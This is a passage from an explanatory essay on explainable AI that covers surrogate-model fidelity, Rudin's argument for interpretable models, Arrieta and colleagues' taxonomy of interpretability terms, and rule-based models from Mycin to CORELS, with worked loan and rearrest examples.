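Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, set three conditions for a practical explanation: it must be relevant to the purpose of the question, enable the hearer to act in a more informed way, and be at least approximately true. "The algorithm said no" may be a reason for a refusal, but it gives the applicant no insight into the decision. The counterfactual that they would have been accepted if they had paid on time is relevant and true, but they cannot go back and change a missed payment. It would be most useful to an applicant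 whose record contained a mistake, since they would know what to challenge.

The lender could suggest a change that the applicant can still make, but the easiest change differs from person to person. Rudin adds that the easiest change can also shift once the person starts trying, for example if a raise is harder to get than expected.

### Surrogate models and fidelity

The lender can read all these answers directly from the formula's arithmetic, but someone has to use another method to produce them for the network. A common method is to train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to reproduce the network's recorded outputs on many cases. *Learning from learning machines* (2021) calls the surrogate "a model of a model".

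The analyst then measures fidelity, the share of cases in which the two models agree. If b is the black box and c the surrogate:

fidelity = (number of tested cases in which c and b give the same output) / (number of tested cases)

Guidotti and colleagues point out that fidelity is calculated like accuracy, but with the black box's outputs in place of the real outcomes. A surrogate can therefore have perfect fidelity to a bad model. If the network mispredicts who will repay, a surrogate with perfect fidelity will make the same mistakes.

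With 90% fidelity over 1,000 applicants, 100 people would get an account that doesn't even fit their own outcome. The percentage alone does not reveal who they are. Suppose the network refuses 100 of the 1,000, and compare two surrogates:

| Surrogate | Agrees on the 100 refusals | Agrees on the 900 approvals | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Approve everyone" | 0 | 900 | 90% |
| A rule based on missed payments | 90 | 810 | 90% |

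The rule "approve everyone" is wrong about every person likely to ask for an explanation, yet it has the same fidelity as a rule that gets 90 of the 100 refusals right. Guidotti and colleagues also mention the F1 score as a measure of fidelity. The F1 score for refusals depends on what share of the model's refusals a surrogate finds and what share of the surrogate's refusals match the model's. "Approve everyone" scores 0, and the other rule scores about 0.64.

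A global surrogate imitates the model across all cases, and it is hard to make one both simple and accurate. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) notes that global rule-based surrogates are often either inaccurate and oversimplified or too complex to understand. Gilpin and colleagues give the example of DeepRED, which turns a deep network into decision trees that stay close to the network's behaviour but can become very large.

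A local surrogate covers only cases close to one decision. The best-known method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, runs the black box on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Local surrogates still make errors despite their narrow range. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) cites accuracy tests in which even the best method reached only about 85% agreement with the black box, and LIME often scored lower.

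### The argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin wants people to use interpretable models instead of such methods for high-stakes decisions. She thinks interpretability has no all-purpose definition, but says an interpretable model usually has a constrained form that makes it useful to someone or consistent with what experts know about the domain. For data in tables, the constraint is often sparsity, meaning few inputs or rules, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. Sparsity makes no sense for the pixels of a photograph, so Rudin and her colleagues built a network that compares parts of a bird photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network adds up the similarities to classify the bird, so the similarities that explain the classification are the ones it used.

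Her argument against explaining black boxes runs as follows:

1. An explanation of a black box is a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of the first one's behaviour.
2. If it reproduced the first model perfectly, it would be equal to that model, and nobody would need the original.
3. So every explanation of a black box that people still need is wrong somewhere.
4. If people cannot know whether the explanation is right in a given case, they cannot trust it.
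5. Without an explanation they can trust, they cannot trust the black box either.

Rudin adds that a surrogate can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in American courts. She says journalists at ProPublica built a linear model of the COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race even after controlling for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. A surrogate can pick up that correlation and make race look like one of the model's reasons.

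Some invented numbers show how. A model predicts rearrest for anyone with more than three earlier arrests and has no information about race. It is applied to 500 people from each of two groups:

| | More than three arrests | Three or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 450 | 50 |
| Group B | 50 | 450 |

Fidelity measures how often a surrogate's outputs match the model's, while faithfulness concerns whether the surrogate correctly describes the process that produced the model's outputs. Suppose a model predicts rearrest for anyone with more than three arrests, and a surrogate predicts it for everyone in group A and nobody in group B. If they agree on 900 of 1,000 people, the surrogate's fidelity is 90%, but it is completely wrong about how the model works. It would be just as wrong at 100% fidelity, which would occur if everyone in group A and nobody in group B had more than three arrests.

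An analyst with access to the model could test whether it uses group membership by changing a person's group, keeping the arrests the same, and checking whether the prediction changes. Outsiders may not be able to run this test on a proprietary tool. Rudin proposes calling the results of such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

Her criticism applies to conclusions about which inputs COMPAS uses, but it does not settle whether the tool's mistakes fall equally on different groups. Guidotti and colleagues cite another ProPublica finding, that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black people as high risk twice as often as white people. Anyone can count such errors without knowing which inputs the model uses, so a bad surrogate does not invalidate the count.

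### Explanations that are true of the model

The claim that explanations are second models fits surrogates, and Rudin presents this as the most common current use of the word "explanation", but it does not fit every explanation. When an analyst reruns an application with the missed payments removed and the network approves it, the analyst learns a fact about the network without having to trust a second model.

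An explanation can also be perfectly accurate without being able to replace the original model. Suppose the network refuses everyone with two or more missed payments, whatever their income. That rule accurately explains why such an applicant was refused, but the lender could not use it in place of the network, because it doesn't cover applicants with fewer missed payments. Rudin's claim that a perfect explanation would equal the original model holds only for explanations that cover every case.

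Rudin's paper gives an example of a small, exact explanation. A lender might refuse a loan if any one of several hundred conditions applies, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". To explain a refusal, the lender needs to show the client only one condition that applied, since that condition alone was enough for a refusal. Rudin uses the example to show that an interpretable model can be long and still give short explanations. A neural network's output can also have reasons of this kind, which Barceló and colleagues call sufficient reasons.

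The lender can read a sufficient reason straight off its list of conditions, but finding one for a network is harder, since even checking a proposed reason is coNP-complete. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites later proofs that finding explanations that are both interpretable and faithful is computationally intractable for most non-trivial models. Counterfactuals are easier to check, because running the network once confirms that a change reverses the decision, but proving that no smaller change would do so can still be very hard.

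Many explanations are incomplete without being wrong. *Explainable AI* (2017) argues that a complete explanation does not require knowing all the causes of an event, because answering a contrastive question requires only identifying the difference between two cases. The lender can leave income out when explaining why the applicant was refused and someone with the same income was approved. By contrast, the explanations for the 100 people whose outcomes the surrogate gets wrong contain a false statement.

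But an explanation can leave out so much that it becomes useless. Rudin shows two saliency maps of the same photograph, which highlight the parts that affected a classifier's output. One map shows the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other shows the evidence for a transverse flute, yet they look almost the same. Both may correctly show which parts of the photograph the network used, but neither explains why it classified the photograph as a husky. People can also use omissions to mislead others deliberately. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to use a simplified description to increase people's trust if those people cannot understand its limitations.

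### Knowing where a surrogate is wrong

Rudin is right that 90% agreement is a poor basis for trusting an explanation if nobody knows which 10% is wrong. But a lender that has both models can run them on the same application and see whether they agree. It could identify all 100 people whose outcome the surrogate gets wrong and avoid giving them the surrogate's explanation. The surrogate gets the outcome right for the other 900, but as the invented arrest model shows, it may do so for reasons the black box never used.

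The lender can also estimate how often the surrogate will agree with the network on future applicants. If it drew the 1,000 applicants at random and found 90% agreement, it could be 95% confident that the true figure for similar applicants is between about 88% and 92%. The estimate would no longer hold if different kinds of people began to apply, and it would not show whether the surrogate's explanations matched how the network reached its decisions.

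Montavon and colleagues show that for networks with piecewise-linear units and no bias terms, the contributions of the inputs add up exactly to the output. For most other models, this kind of decomposition leaves a remainder. Even an exact sum does not determine what the contributions mean, as the two reference cases for the refused applicant showed.

*Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) says that most surrogate models in current use lack such guarantees. Oh cites a proof that widely used methods such as SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network behaves. Sullivan cites experiments in which researchers manipulated the explanations from LIME and SHAP to hide the input that mattered most. A lender could try the same to conceal its use of an input.

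The last step in Rudin's argument, from distrust of the explanation to distrust of the black box, also needs more support. People trust many things they cannot explain, because those things have a good record. Oh discusses computational reliabilism, the philosophical position that technical testing, expert assessment and acceptance by scientific communities can justify relying on an opaque system. Past performance is not always enough, though. The pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk for asthma patients fitted its data well but would have been dangerous to use.

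Rudin also raises objections that apply even when explanations are accurate. COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is, and a judge who doesn't know this may fail to allow for it. A transparent model would let the judge see the omission. Data entry errors are another problem, and even a perfectly faithful explanation of the score would not correct them. If people enter each of the tool's 130 or so factors wrongly 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

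### Comparing explanations with scientific models

Fleisher (2022) argues in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that a surrogate can misrepresent the model it imitates and still be useful. He considers what he calls the rationalisation objection, that a surrogate can only rationalise a black box's decision because it uses a different algorithm and sometimes gives a different prediction. He replies that scientists learn a great deal from idealised models, which misrepresent their subjects on purpose. Surrogates can work in the same way, so adequate understanding requires neither perfect fidelity nor a similar algorithm.

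Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone is not the problem, but asks which falsehoods are harmless. The ideal gas law assumes that the particles of a gas do not interact. Real particles do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature this has almost no effect on the relationship between pressure, volume and temperature. To save computation, a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The model therefore overestimated farms' share of the pollution, and its developers later removed the assumption.

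Sullivan uses an account of idealisation in which a good model keeps whatever makes a difference to the outcome and distorts only what does not. A surrogate for the lender's network might treat the effect of income as a straight line when it is slightly curved, which would be harmless for an applicant whose missed payments decide the outcome. The surrogate that predicts rearrest from group membership fails this test because it replaces the arrests, which decided every case, with something the model never used. Both surrogates could have 90% fidelity, so readers cannot use that percentage to tell a useful idealisation from a misleading one.

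Fleisher thinks that methods such as LIME meet this standard. Sullivan finds that the leading methods for ranking inputs and for producing counterfactuals often fail it, though she thinks researchers could improve them. Someone who uses a surrogate to explain a loan refusal rarely knows as much about where it fails as physicists know about the ideal gas law. Physicists know that the law breaks down at high pressure and have other equations for those conditions. They can also derive more accurate equations and show that at low pressure the extra terms hardly matter.

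Oh defends post-hoc explanations only in science. He distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it predicts. If an explanation of a medical model suggests that some protein matters in a disease, biologists can test the idea in the laboratory, and a good result can be valuable even if the explanation described the model imperfectly. *Learning from learning machines* likewise calls for surrogates that scientists have validated, including with counterfactual tests. The refused applicant, however, wants to know about the lender's model, and an experiment on why people repay loans would not tell them why this model refused them. Oh also excludes proprietary systems, so his defence does not cover COMPAS.

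*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that even in science, post-hoc explanations can support "objectual" understanding of an opaque model, roughly a general grasp of it, only under some conditions. They cannot support explanatory understanding, which on stricter accounts requires knowing how the model actually produced an output, such as the applicant's refusal, and not just how it might have done so.

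### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

Rudin's advice would have a drawback if interpretable models made worse predictions. DARPA's 2016 call for proposals included a chart depicting a smooth trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Rudin objects that the chart did not come from data and that its axes had no scale. She argues that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on tabular data with meaningful inputs. For instance, she reports that a list of three if-then rules predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS.

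Rudin also argues that interpretability can improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. In 2018, FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict credit default and then explain the black box. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well as black boxes, and one she helped build won a prize.

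Rudin hypothesizes that a dataset often allows many different models with nearly the best possible accuracy, and that a large and varied set of such models probably includes a simple one. Finding the simple model can take considerable computation and expertise. Fleisher accepts that an interpretable model is preferable when it is equally accurate, but notes that many developers see a significant advantage for deep networks in tasks such as image recognition and translation. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but reports that networks like her bird classifier are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on.

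A large recent benchmark helps people choose among interpretable models but does not settle this dispute. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, 137 for predicting a number and 79 for choosing between two categories. The methods that consistently predicted numbers best were explainable boosting machines, which add up a learned curve for each input, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. No method was consistently best at choosing categories. Methods that explicitly searched for sparse models took significantly longer to train.

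None of the 16 methods was a black box such as a deep network, so the benchmark cannot measure how much accuracy, if any, people give up by choosing an interpretable model. Billa and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but note that it focused on one family of interpretable models. The datasets Billa and colleagues used are all tabular, the kind of data for which Rudin expects the smallest difference in accuracy.

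## The definitions set out by Arrieta and colleagues in 2020

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues wanted definitions that the whole field could share, whereas Lipton, Rudin, and Doshi-Velez and Kim each defined their terms to suit their own arguments. Their survey, by twelve authors from Spanish and French institutions, first circulated in 2019 and came out in the journal *Information Fusion* in June 2020. It sorts about 400 contributions into two taxonomies, one for machine learning in general and one for deep learning.

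Arrieta and colleagues blame part of the field's confusion on the "interchangeable misuse of interpretability and explainability". Researchers also used "feature importance" and "feature relevance" for the same thing, and they had at least five names, including "saliency maps", "heatmaps" and "attribution", for pictures of what a network responds to.

### Passive, active and a glossary of five terms

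Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define interpretability as a "passive characteristic" of a model, the level at which it makes sense to a human observer. They say this is also called transparency. They define explainability as an "active characteristic", which covers anything a model does with the intent of clarifying its internal functions. The lender's three-number formula is interpretable in this sense because a person can read it, even though it does nothing to clarify how it works. A program that attached "your missed payments took off 3 points" to each refusal would be an example of explainability.

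They then define five terms:

| Term | Definition | What the definition describes |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability, or intelligibility | People understand how the model works without an account of its internal structure | the model |
| Comprehensibility | What the algorithm has learned appears in a form that people can understand | the learning algorithm |
| Interpretability | The ability to explain something, or say what it means, in a way that people understand | not stated |
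| Explainability | Associated with explanation as an interface between people and a decision maker, both accurate and comprehensible | the explanation |
| Transparency | The model is understandable by itself | the model |

The definition of interpretability closely follows Doshi-Velez and Kim, and the definition of explainability comes from Guidotti and colleagues. The definition of comprehensibility rests on a postulate by the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski about what the results of machine learning should look like. Because the definitions come from different sources, they describe different things, and a reader cannot simply rank them as degrees of one property.

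Arrieta and colleagues call understandability the most essential of the five concepts, but they define it twice. In the glossary, it concerns how the model works. A few lines later, it is the degree to which a human can understand a decision the model makes. A refused applicant could understand the refusal without knowing how the model works, so the model could be understandable to that applicant under the second definition but not the first. Arrieta and colleagues conclude that understandability has two sides, the model and the human, which leads them to the idea of an audience.

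### From DARPA's definition to an audience

The survey's main definition, of explainable AI, takes five steps:

1. The authors start from Gunning's definition for the DARPA programme, which promised techniques that would let people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. They object that it leaves out other reasons for wanting explanations, such as fairness and the search for causes.
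2. They try a broader wording, in which an explainable AI is one that produces explanations about its functioning. They reject this too, because it doesn't mention any purpose and because it needs a definition of "explanation".
3. They take one from the Cambridge Dictionary, where an explanation consists of the "details or reasons that someone gives" so that something becomes clear or easier to follow.
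4. They replace "someone" with the model and "something" with the model's functioning.
5. They point out that the choice of details or reasons depends on the audience, and so does whether the result is clear. They therefore add the audience to the definition.

Arrieta and colleagues define an AI as explainable if it offers "details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand" for a given audience.

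This definition does not mention a purpose either, although Arrieta and colleagues rejected the wording in step 2 partly for that reason. They say that the new definition implicitly assumes one. The fourth step also changes who gives the explanation. In the dictionary definition a person gives it, and in most of the cases the survey covers a person or a separate program does, but under the new definition the AI gives it.

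The final definition also omits the glossary's requirement that an explanation be an accurate proxy for the decision maker. Suppose the lender's network came with a program that attributed every refusal to low income. Applicants would find this explanation clear even when it was false. Arrieta and colleagues could reply that a false reason only seems to make the model's functioning clear, and later in the survey they warn against explanations that oversimplify a model's essential features. It would still have been better to include the accuracy requirement in the definition.

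### What an audience changes

The audience is the group of people who are meant to understand a model. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list experts who use the model, people affected by its decisions, managers, regulators and developers. They also match nine goals found in the literature to the audiences most likely to have them. Fairness, for example, matters mainly to regulators and the people affected, while domain experts and data scientists care about whether they can reuse what a model has learned on another problem. The most common goal was to get information about the problem or the model's inner relations. They list only one of the reviewed papers under the goal of privacy.

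An explanation's wording also affects how easily an audience understands it. The survey cites a study in which people estimated outcomes correctly 10% of the time when they saw probabilities and 46% of the time when they saw natural frequencies. "Your probability of repayment is 12%" and "12 out of 100 applicants like you repay" give the same number, but people may find the second much easier to use.

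According to *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025), Zhou and Danks similarly argue that interpretability depends on the audience rather than being intrinsic to a model, because engineers, users and affected people have different goals.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues do not apply the idea when they turn to measurement. Because understanding is hard to measure objectively, they suggest measuring how much a method reduces a model's complexity, for example by counting its parameters. They say the size of this reduction will correspond to how explainable the resulting model is. Cutting a network from a million weights to 100,000 would be a large gain by that measure, but no applicant could follow either version. Later in the paper, they do ask for measures of the audience's satisfaction, trust and mental model, but leave designing them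 to the research community.

### Which models count as transparent

The survey divides models into transparent ones and ones that need post-hoc methods. Transparency has three levels, whose names come from Lipton. A person can think through a simulatable model as a whole, and can understand each part of a decomposable model without additional tools. With an algorithmically transparent model, a person can understand the process from input to output, though perhaps only through mathematical analysis.

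A model can drop from one level of transparency to the next as it becomes larger or more complicated. A decision tree with three tests on income and missed payments is simulatable. A tree with 1,023 such tests is too large to think through as a whole, but it is still decomposable because each test is readable. If the tests also become complicated, such as "Is 0.4 × income − 1.3 × debt ratio above the regional median?", the tree is only algorithmically transparent.

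The same progression applies to regression models. The lender's formula, with its two inputs, is simulatable. With 40 inputs and an extra coefficient for every pair of them, it would have 40 + 780 = 820 coefficients besides the baseline, and a reader would have to study them in groups. If the inputs themselves were hard to interpret, the reader could only analyze the formula mathematically.

The survey classifies eleven types of model:

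| Model type | What makes it harder to follow | Post-hoc methods |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and logistic regression | more inputs and interactions | not needed |
| Decision trees | more tests, complex combinations of inputs | not needed |
| K-nearest neighbours (predicts from similar past cases) | more inputs, a complex measure of similarity | not needed |
| Rule-based learners | more rules, longer rules | not needed |
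| Generalised additive models (add up a curve for each input) | complex curves and interactions | not needed |
| Bayesian models (map how variables depend on each other) | more variables and dependencies | not needed |
| Tree ensembles (combine many trees) | fails all three levels | simplification, feature relevance |
| Support vector machines (draw a boundary between classes) | fails all three levels | simplification, local explanations |
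| Multi-layer neural networks | fails all three levels | simplification, feature relevance, visualisation |
| Convolutional networks (mostly for images) | fails all three levels | feature relevance, visualisation |
| Recurrent networks (for sequences such as text) | fails all three levels | feature relevance |

Simplification means building a simpler surrogate model, and feature relevance means scoring how much each input influenced the output. The survey also lists explanations in text and explanations by example. The categories overlap, as with LIME, which counts as both simplification and a local explanation because it builds a local surrogate.

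The table sorts models by type, but the three levels depend largely on size, which leads to odd results. Suppose a lender averages the scores of two trees with three tests each. A clerk could work out the result with four tests and one average, yet tree ensembles fail all three levels, while the single tree with 1,023 tests passes as transparent. Arrieta and colleagues make an exception for the smallest neural network, a single unit much like the lender's formula, which they count as simulatable.

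### Testing the definitions against each other

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues equate interpretability with transparency and then define it as an ability to explain. The lender's network fits only the second description. It is not transparent, because nobody can follow it as it stands, but an analyst who reruns an application can explain the refusal in understandable terms. The two descriptions would be consistent if only explanations that people read directly from the model counted, though interpretability and transparency would then be one concept with two glossary entries. This reading would still conflict with their statement that post-hoc techniques enhance a model's interpretability, which would be impossible if interpretability meant transparency.

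The claim that explainability is an activity of the model is easier to fix. When an analyst uses LIME, the network only makes predictions, and a separate program explains them. The definition works if "model" means the whole system, including the program that explains it. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) define explainability this way in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, where an AI system is explainable if its model is interpretable or if the system also contains an interpretable and faithful explanation. Whether a network is explainable could then depend on whether the lender using it had installed such a program.

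The survey also ties explainability to post-hoc methods and, in the next sentence, calls it the broader concept. These statements are consistent if explainability includes both post-hoc methods and transparent models, as it does in the survey's taxonomy. But a transparent model can be a formula on paper, which takes no action. If such a model belongs under explainability, then explainability is not always active, and the survey's initial contrast between active explainability and passive interpretability no longer separates the two terms.

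Interpretability can also come from a model's design and depend on the observer without any real conflict. The design determines what there is to follow, and how much of it an observer can follow depends on their knowledge. On this reading, though, anyone who calls a model interpretable has to specify who it is interpretable to.

The classification table lists logistic regression as needing no post-hoc analysis, but according to the text, non-experts may need some, mainly visualisation. The two agree if the table is about experts, and the text explicitly allows one model to fall into both categories depending on who interprets it. The table should have specified its audience, since the paper's definition of explainability requires one, but only the row on Bayesian models mentions an audience.

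The hardest claim to defend is that the three levels are nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent, as Arrieta and colleagues say. This is false in Lipton's senses of the terms. If the lender renamed its inputs *a* and *b* and hid what they stood for, a clerk could still calculate every score. The formula would be simulatable but not decomposable, because its inputs would mean nothing to the clerk. Lipton's algorithmic transparency concerns training, and a network with three units may be small enough to work through by hand even if nobody can prove that its training would settle on a single solution.

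Arrieta and colleagues did change the definitions. They describe simulatability as something added to a decomposable model, and algorithmic transparency as understanding the process from input to output. These changes make the levels nested by definition. But when Arrieta and colleagues explain why deep networks are not algorithmically transparent, they return to training. They write that nobody can fully observe how a deep network's error varies with its parameters, so training has to rely on approximation.

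If training counts, the three-unit network is a counterexample to the nesting. If it doesn't, Arrieta and colleagues need another reason to exclude deep networks, since a deep network also computes its output from its input by fully specified arithmetic. They could cite the fact that mathematicians can analyse a huge regression more completely than a deep network, but this is a difference of degree, and the table presents it as a sharp line.

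### What later authors kept and what they changed

The 2020 paper by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues has 9,856 citations in the Scopus database, according to Tecnalia, the research centre where the lead author worked. Many authors who cite its definitions have also changed them, often in the parts that cause problems.

The contrast between passive and active is an example. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) adopts it, describing explainability as the characteristic by which an object "makes itself interpretable" to someone. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) still treats interpretability as a property of the model, but says that the explanation method, not the model, explains things to the user. Sokol and Flach keep the words "by the model" in their summary but put them in brackets.

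Markus and colleagues write that they follow Barredo Arrieta and colleagues in treating interpretability as a property related to an explanation, but the 2020 survey calls it a characteristic of a model. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of surveys, quotes Markus and colleagues' sentence without the credit to Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, as one of three examples of how little researchers agree. It then proposes that explainability provides insights to a "targeted audience" to fulfil a need, and that interpretability is how far those insights make sense given what that audience knows. These definitions keep the 2020 survey's reference to an audience, but they apply interpretability to the insights rather than the model.

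Belle and Papantonis (2020) also reproduce most of the classification table, including nine of its eleven model types, in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, a guide written mainly for industry. Like the original, their version lists logistic regression as needing no post-hoc analysis and does not specify for which audience.

Siciliano, Bucarelli and colleagues (2021), in *NEWRON*, used the levels to describe a neural network they had redesigned so that people could read rules from its parameters. They call their models decomposable and, "in some cases", also algorithmically transparent. They therefore used the levels without the nesting, which would make every decomposable model algorithmically transparent. They also cite the survey as showing a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. Arrieta and colleagues do assert this trade-off, but their diagram of it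 is only tentative, and they write that more complex models are not necessarily more accurate when the data are well structured.

Authors still disagree about what algorithmic transparency means, even in papers from 2026. Siciliano and colleagues include both the process that sets the parameters and the process that produces an output. Billa and colleagues credit the three levels to Lipton and others but define algorithmic transparency as openness of the process from input to output, as Barredo Arrieta and colleagues do. *Interpretability is not Explainability* (2023) and *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) keep Lipton's sense, in which the term concerns the learning algorithm.

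### Surveys that went another way

In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel reviewed more than 50 surveys and merged their concepts into one taxonomy. They separate terms that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat as equivalent. They call a model transparent if a person understands its mechanism, and interpretable if the person can also understand its purpose. Comprehensibility also requires interaction, meaning that people can explore the explanation step by step or correct the system.

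Someone who receives the lender's formula without knowing that it concerns loans can still follow the arithmetic, so for them the formula is transparent in Schwalbe and Finzel's sense but not interpretable. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define comprehensibility by how an algorithm represents what it has learned, so the ability to correct a system would be irrelevant to their definition.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, deliberately treats interpretability and explainability as the same, because researchers use both words for similar work and a strict distinction could exclude relevant papers.

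Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) make the opposite complaint in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, that much of the literature on explainability confuses it with interpretability. They decline to add "yet another dull taxonomy" of terms. They use "interpretable machine learning" to mean creating models that are not black boxes, and "explainable AI" to mean trying to explain black boxes. They insist that interpretable machine learning is not a subset of explainable AI, whereas Barredo Arrieta and colleagues make it one by calling explainability the broader concept and classifying transparent models under it.

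Rudin and colleagues think that surveys which put interpretable models and explanations of black boxes under one heading make them look like alternative choices, when explaining a black box can be dangerous in high-stakes decisions. They add that most authors assume a black box without asking whether an interpretable model would be as accurate. This criticism applies less to Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, who endorse guidelines that recommend considering interpretable models first.

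*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on the field's open problems, repeats the survey's phrase about "details or reasons" as one attempt to define an explainable system. It reports that some researchers consider the search for definitions futile, while others continue to propose new ones.

Later surveys have used parts of the scheme. *Systematic Literature Review* (2025), on explainable AI in education, adopts its distinction between transparency, a property of the model, and understandability, the degree to which a person comprehends how the model makes decisions. Palar and colleagues, who take their main definitions from another source, keep the word "transparent" for models such as decision trees. They call a model interpretable only if its mathematical form is transparent and this gives people a meaningful understanding of the model, so a model can be transparent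 without being interpretable.

The confusion between interpretability and explainability that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues complained about persists. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* credits Doshi-Velez and Kim with a definition of explainability, and a footnote added after publication corrects this to interpretability. Zhong lists Barredo Arrieta and colleagues among those who use the two words interchangeably or treat the distinction as secondary. This is unfair to their stated position, but they do use the words interchangeably in their introduction, where they promise a "novel definition of explainability" and later call it the "aforementioned novel definition of interpretability".

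Later researchers have kept the idea of an audience more than the glossary, at least in principle. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 papers that tested explanations on people. They found no unified definition of explainability, but "user", "human" and "understand" were among the most frequent words in the definitions. Of the 121 studies in these papers, only 34 recorded what participants knew about AI, and 57 recorded what they knew about the system's subject, such as medicine or finance. If explainability depends on the audience, a lender could not tell from most of these studies whether an explanation that worked for the participants would work for its applicants.

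## If-then rules as the ideal of an understandable model

Many researchers picture an understandable model as a short set of if-then rules, such as "If the applicant has missed two or more payments, refuse the loan." A computer can run this rule and a loan officer can read it, so the same rule determines the decision and explains how it was made. In a neural network, the weights determine the decision, and someone has to produce the explanation separately.

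Rules appear on both sides of the distinction between interpretability and explainability. Mumuni and Mumuni rank rule sets among the most interpretable models, but they also give logical rules as an example of the explicit descriptions that make a model explainable. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, add that a whole rule set is a global account, while the one rule that applies to a particular case can serve as a local explanation. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, list two other families of interpretable models: those that weigh inputs and those that compare a case with known examples.

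### From Mycin's rules to learned rules

Mycin, a medical program from the 1970s, stored its knowledge of infections as several hundred if-then rules. During a consultation, it asked the doctor for facts, such as the results of a culture. The doctor could respond to a question by typing WHY, and the program displayed the rule it was trying to apply, the conditions it had already confirmed, and the conclusion that would follow. Typing WHY again displayed the rule that needed that conclusion, and so on up the chain. Typing HOW listed the rules the program had used to reach a conclusion. The program produced these explanations by translating its own rules into English, so nobody had to write them in advance.

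Specialists supplied Mycin's rules, but researchers in machine learning wanted programs that could find rules in data. In his 1983 comprehensibility postulate, Ryszard Michalski proposed that what a program learns from examples should be a symbolic description, similar in meaning and structure to one a human expert might give after seeing the same examples. Each part should make sense as a single "chunk" of information that translates directly into ordinary language. For example, "has missed two or more payments" meets this standard, but "0.4 × income − 1.3 × debt ratio is above 2" does not. Fürnkranz and colleagues note that Michalski considered the postulate crucial, but that later researchers rarely did more to meet it than keep their models simple.

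Five years later Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning, each more demanding than the last:

- **Weak:** the program predicts better as it gets more data.
- **Strong:** it also states what it has learned in explicit symbolic form.
- **Ultra-strong:** it also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied the data alone.

A neural network that predicts loan repayment meets only the weak criterion, while a program that prints 500 correct rules meets the strong one. The program would meet the ultra-strong criterion only if loan officers who studied its rules judged new applications better than colleagues who had only read past files. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that this criterion makes explanation an empirical question, and credits Muggleton and colleagues with the first experiment to demonstrate ultra-strong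 learning.

Muggleton and colleagues also defined comprehensibility in a measurable way, and *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) reproduces their definition. A set of rules' comprehensibility to a group of people is the average accuracy with which those people can classify new cases after studying the rules briefly and without looking at them again. If loan officers classify 170 of 200 new applications as the rules would, the rules' comprehensibility is 85% for loan officers, though it might be much lower for applicants.

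Readable rules can also do harm. Lun Ai and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people simple two-person games using machine-learned rules. Compared with people who taught themselves, learners did significantly better when the rules fell within a "cognitive window", roughly the limits of what people can take in and apply, and significantly worse when the rules fell outside it. A program can therefore meet Michie's strong criterion and still leave its students worse off than if it had given them no rules.

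### Three rules for predicting rearrest

A well-known modern example comes from CORELS, a program that Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) presented in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. It produces rule lists, in which the first rule that applies decides the case. From the records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, it learned this list for predicting whether someone would be charged with a new crime within two years:

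1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict rearrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.

If no rule applies, the list predicts no rearrest. Three invented people show how it works:

| Person | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
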